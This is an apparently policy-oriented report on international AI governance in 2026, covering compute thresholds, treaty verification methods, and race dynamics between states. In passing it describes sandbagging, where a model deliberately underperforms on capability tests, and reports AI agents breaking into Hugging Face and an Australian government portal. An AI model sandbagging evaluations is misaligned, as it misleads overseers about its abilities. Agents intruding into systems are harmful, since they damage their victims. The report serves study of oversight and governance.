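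Its organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use or regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first, as IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported. This suggests that a global framework that only limited dangerous models would disappoint many governments.

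The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), which didn't mention any new rules. Xinhua reported that the next meeting will take place in New York in May 2027. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" and thought smaller groups of countries should act first, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026). States can discuss the six functions at the Dialogue, but it doesn't perform any of them.

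The international network of AI safety institutes is much smaller and more practical. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from nine countries and the EU, but not China. Some members have other names, and the AI Office represents the EU. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the institutes as perhaps the first kind of AI governance body that several governments built to a similar design.

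The institutes can help with standards by running tests together and comparing methods. If the British and Japanese institutes get different results from the same model, they can find out whether the model or the test caused the difference. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats joint evaluations as one measure of a country's international cooperation, and uses the network's announcements to track them. But the network can't decide what level of danger is unacceptable, or make a company hand over its model.

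Engineers also write technical standards through older bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Von Ingersleben, cited by Maas and Villalobos, found that American and Chinese experts readily cooperate there, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical standards. Technical standards may be the most underrated way for the two countries to work together, though writing them is slow.

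### What nobody does

| Function | Who performed it internationally in December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report | Access to information that companies keep private |
| Setting standards | Technical standards bodies and the network of institutes, in part | An agreed level of danger that no model may exceed |
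| Warning of incidents | No worldwide system | A duty to tell an international body |
| Checking compliance | Nobody, though the OECD publishes companies' own answers | An inspector or auditor who answers to states jointly |
| Enforcing limits | Nobody | Shared limits, and a penalty for exceeding them |
| Sharing benefits | UN bodies, on a small scale | Money |

The UN has plans for sharing the benefits of AI. Baerbock said in July that a proposed AI fund would go before the General Assembly at its next session, but that it was too early to discuss figures. The same month, the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission to widen access to AI. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but no academics or civil society groups. The UN modelled it on a broadband commission set up in 2010, though 2.2 billion people are still offline.

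Some governments enforce limits outside their borders, but only for their own purposes. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, for example, have restricted sales of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China. These export controls show that governments can limit the inputs to AI when they want to, but the controls are aimed at a rival. A shared limit would also have to bind the countries that impose it.

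The missing warning system is the most surprising gap, because states could set one up without agreeing on any limits. The UN panel noted that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. If an AI agent breaks into a Kenyan ministry one week and a Brazilian hospital the next, each victim may think it has found an isolated bug.

Nuclear power offers a good precedent for reporting accidents. In April 1986 the Soviet Union did not disclose the Chernobyl disaster until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention, run through the IAEA, that requires a country to tell others about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across its borders. The convention did not require them to close any reactors. Maas and Villalobos listed the convention and the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring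 an international health emergency among the promising examples that writers on AI had overlooked.

A duty to warn other governments about AI incidents would be easier to evade than the nuclear one, because they have no equivalent for break-ins of the Swedish monitors that detected Chernobyl's fallout. OpenAI itself was slow to notice the break-in in Australia, and another government could not have detected it from outside. A warning may also come too late to help if an agent spreads faster than officials can read it. Even so, a duty to warn would have informed the Australian government weeks earlier.

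The Call for Control asks states to explore an institution that would fill some of these gaps, but doesn't give the institution any power to stop a model. Even checking compliance requires a list of the models and computers that the rules would cover, which states haven't yet agreed on.

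## Which systems the rules would cover, and how compliance could be checked

States could apply the rules to models that took an enormous amount of computation to train (a compute threshold) or that have shown a dangerous ability (a capability threshold). Developers count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The biggest training runs take more than 10²⁶ of them.

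A compute threshold is easy to apply. A company can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run before training starts, so a regulator can ask for safeguards before the model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so everyone else would avoid the paperwork. The drawback is that computation is only a proxy for danger. A threshold could cover a huge but harmless weather-forecasting model and miss a much smaller, dangerous one trained on virology.

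A capability threshold deals with the danger directly, but somebody has to build the model before anyone can test it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that evaluations of dangerous capabilities don't cover failures nobody has thought of. A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the open-ended problems of evaluation.

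Compute thresholds and tests work better together. A regulator could use compute to decide which models to examine closely, then use tests to decide what the developer may do with them. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends roughly this use of compute thresholds, as a "pre-screen" for models that may turn out to be highly capable.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet the Act's requirements for the most capable models. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is safe enough, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it has concerns about that model.

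California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, to help decide which developers they cover. The number comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used it to decide which training runs companies had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

People who want a treaty disagree much more widely about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another proposal would ban those above 10²⁵, and two would ban those above 10²⁷. MIRI's threshold for a ban is a hundredth of California's threshold for regulation.

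A threshold at any of these numbers is partly arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers into two groups. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is probably about as dangerous as one trained with 11 × 10²⁵, but only the second counts as a frontier model in California.

### How a compute threshold ages

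Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C* divided by *g*ᵗ after *t* years. Nobody knows *g* precisely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and the table shows how much the result depends on *g*.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years for what took 10²⁶ | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
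|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 25 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 15 months |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | About 7 months |

If progress is threefold a year, a company could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ model in three years without reaching even the EU's lower threshold. At sixfold a year, it would need only about one and a half times the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The sixtyfold row implies less than a five-hundredth of GPT-3's computation, and it's hard to believe that progress could continue at that rate for three years. Even the difference between threefold and sixfold becomes a factor of eight over the same period.

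Regulators could lower the threshold as efficiency improves. The European Commission can do this fairly quickly because changing the AI Act's threshold doesn't require a new law. But each reduction brings in more developers, including universities and small companies, and makes the rule harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* warns that regulating AI through computation would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

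Lawmakers also face pressure to raise the threshold. As companies buy more chips, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer at the frontier, and their developers will reasonably complain. But raising it may exempt smaller models that are just as dangerous as those that prompted the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a harsher view from the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

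### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations and a state attempts one in secret. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The state would therefore need about 29,000 such chips to finish in that time.

The assumption fits Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and large runs typically achieve roughly 40% of that because chips spend time waiting for data. Nvidia's later B200 is more than twice as fast, so about 13,000 of them would be enough if they ran at the same percentage of their peak speed. Electricity use would fall by less than the number of chips, because each B200 uses more power.

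Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), so 29,000 would draw about 29 MW continuously for more than three months. All of that electricity turns into heat, which the building has to remove.

### Finding the data centre

Large data centres can be identified by the equipment they use to remove heat. A 10 MW data centre needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, though the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

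Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit on this single study and acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

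Our imaginary state's data centre, at 29 MW, is well above the limit. The state could get below it in two simple ways:

- It could take longer. Over a full year it would need only about 7,900 chips, drawing 8 MW.
- It could spread the work. Six sites with about 5,000 chips each would draw 5 MW apiece and could train one model over the internet, though less efficiently than a single site.

A lower threshold would also make violations easier to hide, because a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 2,900 chips for 100 days, and Clymer's program missed a slightly larger facility.

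*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines the second trick and recommends that governments require owners to register clusters above a certain speed or amount of chip memory, track chips, examine accounts and encourage whistleblowers. Registration helps only if someone can catch owners who don't register, but it would make an undeclared cluster a violation regardless of its use.

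A state can also hide a large facility by putting it underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though those at the upper end would be hard to hide. Some people also worry about data centres under the sea, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it's unclear whether anyone could build one big enough to train a frontier model. Such a project might also need help from one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centres, whose staff could reveal it.

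### Accounting for the chips

Hiding a cluster is easier than hiding where its chips came from. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record each new AI chip and track it to the data centre where it will be used. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

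*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on chips for this reason, and because many scattered buildings can act as one data centre. Chip records would also reveal fairly little. They show who owns how much computing power and where, which rivals would like to know, but contain no models or algorithms. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely more sensitive.

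The difficulty is with chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete the 10²⁶ run in about three days. The unaccounted-for chips probably belong to many different owners, most of whom aren't hiding anything, but whoever enforces a treaty would need to find them when it came into force.

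Inspectors could then check, in person or remotely, that a declared chip had not moved. For remote checks, the chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the time it took to reply would indicate its approximate location. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

The United States could try some of these methods without waiting for a treaty, because it already restricts exports of AI chips and wants to know where the chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers video inspections of data centres relatively established, though intrusive to set up. Comparing a customer's declared use of its chips with its line of business is also established, and it is cheap and not intrusive. Audits of how much computing power a cloud company rents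 to each customer would be new. These checks show who has the chips far better than they show what the chips are doing, so a customer that passes them could still be training something forbidden.

### Confirming what a training run did

Inspectors can't learn much about a model by looking at the building. As Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, noted, training a beneficial model and training one for criminals take the same hardware, and differ at most in code and data. He proposed a way to check what chips have done without publishing a company's secrets:

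1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The company keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the company to match every snapshot to a recorded run.
4. The company and the inspectors jointly re-run parts of the training on secure computers, to confirm that the record really does produce those weights.

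The company would first hand over hashes, which are short codes computed from the records. A hash lets inspectors confirm later that nobody has altered a record, but doesn't let them read it.

Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and used 29,000 of them, or 2.9%, for the forbidden run. The probability that a sample of 100 chips misses all of them is 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So inspectors would pick at least one chip used in the run about 95% of the time, and a sample of 160 would raise that to 99%. This works only if the snapshots are genuine and the list of chips is complete.

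#### Security features inside the chips

Whether snapshots are genuine depends on the chip's security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, the first of which is the chip's own security features. These features would give the clearest view of what a chip had done. One called Confidential Computing could also let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the company. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried something similar with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

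These features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. A state trying to cheat on a treaty would have much better equipment and possession of the chips. Designers often can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

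#### Devices outside the chips

The second and third layers avoid this by attaching separate equipment, which both sides could inspect and might fit existing data centres. Network taps copy a sample of the data that chips send each other, and analysts compare it with the work the owner declared. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler version that records only the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This version would provide raw evidence of how a known cluster was used, but couldn't reveal an undeclared cluster.

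Sensors, the third layer, measure things like power use. If the owner declares work that should take 20 MW and the meter shows 49 MW, the other 29 MW needs explaining. In a 1,000 MW data centre, though, a secret 29 MW training run would account for only 2.9% of the power, so a 3% measurement error could hide it. Sensors also can't show that the declared work is real, so inspectors would have to re-run samples of it on computers both sides trust, which nobody has built yet.

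Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting what chips can do, which would leave less to interpret. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers, but chips training a large model together exchange far too much data for them. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment but none of the company's code.

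### Inspectors and insiders

Inspections could begin immediately if states allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and return occasionally to check that nothing had been moved. Arms control treaties have made similar visits routine. Under the START treaties, for example, Russia let Americans carry out random inspections of its missiles. The host's staff accompany the inspectors to limit spying.

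But inspectors can't learn what chips are computing by counting them. To find out today, they would need to look at a company's code and models, which are its most valuable secrets. Otherwise they could ask the owner to turn the machines off. Cutting the power works on any chip, and inspectors can fairly easily confirm that a building has stopped drawing 29 MW, so a complete halt is easier to verify than a limit on particular kinds of training. IFP, an American think tank that doesn't want a halt, warns in a 2026 report on automated AI research that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

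The last three of Baker and colleagues' layers rely on people who know what their employer is doing. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A state that wanted to train a similar model secretly would have to keep a lot of people quiet, as well as the builders and electricians. Verifiers could learn the truth in three ways:

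- Whistleblowers could report violations deliberately. Under a formal programme, employees would see parts of what their employer had declared and meet verifiers regularly in person, so that silence wouldn't depend on who dared to make contact. Anonymous reports and financial rewards would help too.
- Interviews could expose inconsistencies between employees' stories, even if all of them were trying to protect the employer.
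- Intelligence agencies could recruit sources and intercept messages without the other state's cooperation.

Whistleblower programmes are cheap, need no new technology and can reveal almost any kind of cheating. Governments that signed the Paris Call have already promised confidential channels, although for reporting systemic risks in general rather than breaches of a treaty. It is much less clear whether such programmes would work against a determined state. An engineer who reports a violation in San Francisco could lose their job, and one in an authoritarian country could face far worse. Two former OpenAI employees believe they lost their jobs because of their contacts with evaluators. A state careful to hide a violation would also choose a few loyal people for the work and watch them closely, and it would need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the research.

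The table sums up the methods that could form part of a treaty.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 MW | Location and approximate size | In use |
| Chip records and location checks | Missing or diverted chips | Who owns computing power, and where | Visits possible now; remote checks need more secure chips |
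| Security features in chips | What each chip computed, and which model it ran | Little if secure; possibly weights and code if hacked | Early versions exist, but a state could probably break them |
| Network taps | Work that doesn't match the owner's declaration | Data passing between chips, unless analysed confidentially | Pilots |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running of samples | Large amounts of undeclared work | Patterns of use, plus samples of code and data | Unsolved technical problems |
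| On-site inspections | Undeclared chips and tampering | The layout of the site, and more if inspectors see code | Possible now with the host's consent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that employees know about | Whatever they disclose, ideally within an agreed scope | Possible now; reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation, including hidden sites | Anything the agency can steal | In use; results hard to share |

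Chip records and whistleblowers would work well together, because a violator would have to evade both and they fail for different reasons. For example, a forged delivery note may fool an auditor, but the person who unloaded the truck would know it was false and could report it.

### After training

Most of these methods detect large training runs, but a dangerous model may not require a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is at most 10²⁴, which about 290 chips could perform in 100 days. The same paper points to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers and gets comparable abilities with much less computation.

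A developer can also make a finished model more capable by using more computation for inference, which means running the model rather than training it. For example, the model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* found that every existing compute threshold triggers duties based on training computation alone. A model just below a threshold at release could therefore perform like models above it a year later, without further training.

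Copied weights are the hardest case. As Shavit acknowledged, once somebody has trained a model illegally, others can copy its weights without detection and run them on consumer hardware. A thief who steals a legal model doesn't need a training run, so inspectors would have no 29 MW data centre to photograph and no large chip order to trace. Policing this through hardware would require monitoring people's own computers, which Shavit considered highly unacceptable. Scher and Thiergart's alternative is to keep the weights from ever leaving the data centre and to monitor that data centre closely. This could work for a company's secret models but not for open-weight ones.

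### What nobody can check yet

In December 2026, a government could confirm with reasonable confidence that a rival had no undisguised data centre big enough for our example. It couldn't confirm any of the following:

- that a known data centre was doing only the work its owner had declared, unless inspectors could see the code or the owner switched the machines off;
- that the rival had no well-hidden cluster of 10,000 or more chips;
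- that nobody was fine-tuning or running a copied model on a small number of chips;
- that a model's test results showed everything it could do.

Researchers are fairly optimistic about verifying rules on what data centres compute. Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't verify such rules if they agreed on them immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited success with AI in weapons. Scher and Thiergart also thought most methods would need years of research. They said the quickest device to develop, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work, would take less than two years to design and test. Engineers could then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but warned that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested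 against people trying hard to break them.

Little effort has gone into verification so far. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on its technical side, and reports that most promising ideas haven't become working prototypes. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure devices attached to AI chips, and expected another $2–10 million in 2025 for a broader range of hardware.

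Some engineers have started building tools to check compliance. Amodo, a hardware firm, is testing network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers and let a government-funded team attack it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be more informative than the developers' own claims. IFP wants to hold a competition in which teams sign mock agreements on how to use their chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating.

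Efficiency gains could also make a compute threshold outdated within five years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the example run will need about 120 H100s by then instead of 29,000, and at sixfold it will need four. Harack and colleagues allowed for such rapid progress and intended their scheme to cover small data centres too. Baker and colleagues think that indefinitely preventing the spread of any particular capability probably isn't viable. They would use verification to monitor the newest models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before everyone can build models like them.

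## Why states have not agreed

Better ways to detect cheating would remove only one of the reasons states have not agreed to limit powerful AI. Two governments can end up in a race even if both would prefer having no race to having one.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race for the most powerful AI or hold back. The payoffs below are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

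| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 for racing and 4 for holding back. If B races, A gets 2 for racing and 0 for holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets 2, though each would have got 4 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

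Suppose a treaty's inspectors would catch a lone racer half the time, and the penalty, perhaps trade sanctions, would lower its payoff by 4. A lone racer's expected payoff would then fall to 5 − ½ × 4 = 3, less than the 4 it would get by holding back. But racing would still be the better choice if the other state were racing too.

A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, while racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* + 2. Holding back is best when *p* is at least two-thirds.

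Better inspections lower the amount of trust the states need:

| Chance of catching a lone racer | Lone racer's expected payoff | How sure a state must be that the other will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 67% |
| 75% | 2 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 40% |

If inspectors have less than a 25% chance of catching a cheat, no amount of trust is enough for a state to hold back. Even if inspectors catch every cheat, each state must be at least 40% sure that the other will hold back, because penalizing the cheat doesn't compensate the state that held back, which still gets a payoff of 0.

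The game leaves out much of what real governments face. They can hold back to varying degrees, and they deal with each other repeatedly. They start from different positions, and companies make many of the decisions. Inspectors sometimes make false accusations. The game also assumes a penalty, which in practice another state has to impose, and ignores the possibility that the race itself ends in disaster. Several of these omissions reappear below as reasons agreement is hard.

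### A race with several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and precautions slow it down. The team with the best combination of ability and haste wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's level of safety.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. *n* is the number of teams, and *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. *e* is enmity, which is 0 when a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 when it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

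With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of ½, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. But if the two teams resent losing only half as much, both take every precaution and the risk disappears. The model is very simple, so its percentages are not forecasts, but it suggests that making defeat less frightening could help as much as inspections.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it has to give up to overtake the leader. Treaty inspections could therefore add to the danger if they reveal how good a rival's models are. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a rival is keeping to the limits without exposing its abilities, which some proposed verification tools would allow.

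### Military and economic rivalry

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the case for racing in November 2026. He said American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the United States stopped for a year and China didn't, Chinese hackers might have better tools than the Americans defending against them, which corresponds to the payoff of 0 in the game.

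Both countries also have a lot of money at stake. China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Bessent's argument is weak because a lead in AI protects a country only from foreign models. American AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, and a bigger American lead would not have made either break-in less likely. Rival countries can also agree to limit weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

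The United States and China are not starting from equal positions. Bessent thought that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. If he is right, the United States could slow down somewhat and still keep its lead, but it would also have less reason to make concessions in exchange for a Chinese promise. A limit on training that applied equally to everyone would keep China in second place, and Chinese officials could reasonably see it as an extension of the chip controls.

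The United States and China are also trying to hurt each other. On 16 November, three days before President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that China's suspension of its ban on exporting minerals such as gallium and germanium to the United States was due to expire later that month. These measures probably raise *e*, the level of enmity between competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

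### Disagreement about the risk

Governments that accept the same facts can still disagree about whether to race if they put different odds on a disaster. In the earlier two-state game, without the treaty, we now assume that any race, by one state or both, might end in a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 20.

A government that puts the chance of disaster at 10% subtracts 2 from every outcome in which somebody races. Its payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 3, so it would hold back if it were at least two-thirds sure that the other government would too. A government that puts the chance at 1% subtracts only 0.2 and still expects 4.8 from racing alone, so it races. The worried government then races as well, because it would suffer from a disaster either way and does not want to fall behind as well.

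The best reason not to worry, or at least to wait, is that regulating an imaginary danger does harm. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. Huang sells the chips, so he would lose from a slowdown, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If rules delay a model that would have helped doctors find tumours earlier, some patients will die because of the delay, and nobody will count those deaths.

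But much of the harm was no longer hypothetical when Huang spoke in September. At the same meeting, European commissioner Henna Virkkunen cited a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Waiting for actual harm is also a poor policy when a government couldn't undo the harm. It works better for faulty products, where a regulator can learn from the first few cases and order a recall.

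Neither Trump nor Xi dismisses the risk. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November but added that people had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully. The two governments would probably agree on a list of dangers but may disagree much more about how likely the worst of them are. Neither has published an estimate.

### Sovereignty

Even a government that takes no money from AI companies has reasons to dislike an international agency that could stop an American or Chinese company from releasing its best model. The agency would have more influence over the economy of the company's home country than most of that country's elected or appointed officials, and voters couldn't remove the agency's director. Countries with no labs could outvote the countries that have them, and would lose little if the rules turned out to be too strict.

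Designers of global frameworks have tried to answer the objection about sovereignty. Under a certification scheme, for example, national regulators would keep all powers over companies. Governments have also accepted outside rules when the benefits were large enough, most obviously in aviation.

For a small country, sovereignty can be a reason to support an international body. Australia had no say in how OpenAI supervised the agent that entered an Australian government server. In June 2026, the American order on Anthropic's models cut off users in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. Those governments have little control over frontier AI to lose, and a seat in an international body would give them some. The United States and China have a great deal of control to give up, which helps explain why leaders of small and medium-sized countries have been much keener on such a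 body.

### Who gets the benefits

Countries without frontier AI may worry that others will use safety as a reason to deny them the technology. Xi appealed to this worry in July, warning that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China also has its own complaint about access. Eastland reported that in September a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its best models from China.

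The suspicion has some basis. The countries that restrict exports in the name of security are often the ones whose companies profit from being ahead. A country that already has good models would also accept a limit on new ones much more easily than a country whose schools and hospitals have none.

The usual proposal is a bargain like the nuclear one, in which countries accept limits in return for access. Much of what poor countries ask for doesn't conflict with limits. For example, a model that helps Kenyan teachers prepare lessons doesn't have to be at the frontier. Access to the most capable models, particularly open-weight ones, is harder to reconcile with limits. Xi proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, which would help countries that can't afford Western subscriptions. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody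 can take them back.

### Weak enforcement

If nobody enforces an agreement, it restrains only the states that already meant to keep it. This is a particular worry with AI because the United States and China can each veto UN sanctions, and other countries can't easily do without their technology. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the G20, where governments discussed AI in 2026, can't compel its members to do anything.

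But a treaty between two states doesn't always need a court. Suppose A and B play the first version of the game every year, with no penalties, and each will race forever once it discovers that the other has cheated. A state that keeps its promise gets 4 every year, while one that cheats gets 5 this year and 2 every year after, so cheating gains 1 now and loses 2 in each later year. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile for any state that values each year's payoff at least a third as much as the previous year's.

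The threat of retaliation has kept some arms agreements going for decades. It works only if a state can find out reasonably soon that another has cheated, and can catch up afterwards. An AI agreement may not meet these conditions. Verification tools can't yet guarantee that cheating would be detected in time, and if one year of secret racing gave the cheater a permanent advantage, the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

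Agreements without penalties can also have some effect. Stan argued that language agreed at the G20 becomes a reference point for governments when they act at home. A minister who wants to require incident reports can quote it to a reluctant finance ministry, but ministers who oppose the requirement can quote it too.

### States and companies outside the agreement

If twenty countries limit their own labs, they face the same problem as one country regulating alone, because rival labs elsewhere keep working and build the dangerous model anyway. The Call for Control has this problem, since the countries with most of the frontier labs have not signed it.

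Members could respond by restricting trade, as the certification proposals suggest, or by withholding chips. Neither method works well against the United States, which designs most of those chips.

How much outsiders matter depends on what the members agree to do. A limit on training achieves little if the leading developers are outside it. But if Canada, Kenya and Norway warn each other about AI break-ins, all three benefit whether or not China joins, and none of them falls behind in a race. The same goes for sharing evaluation methods. A small group can therefore start with warnings and tests, but it would have to solve the problem of outsiders before it could impose limits.

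### The American position

On 1 September 2026, G20 ministers and officials began a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Beforehand, a White House official said the United States would ask them to create no new institutions for governing AI. Stan thought the request was effective because it was about procedure. The Americans were trying to prevent other countries from setting up bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules they preferred.

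At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation." He also opposed anything else that would control and stifle AI. He had repeatedly warned that far-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

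His officials have also given an economic reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, argued that flexible policies designed to promote innovation would drive growth and prosperity, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. He presented this as advice for every country, not only a defence of American interests. Poorer countries may well find it attractive, since many of them mainly want growth from AI.

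The administration objects to others controlling American AI companies, not to controlling AI as such. It has told a company to keep foreigners away from its models, reviewed some models before release and repeatedly tightened the rules on chips. This objection leaves some room for agreement, because Trump evidently didn't think a direct channel to Beijing counted as globalist regulation.

### The Chinese position

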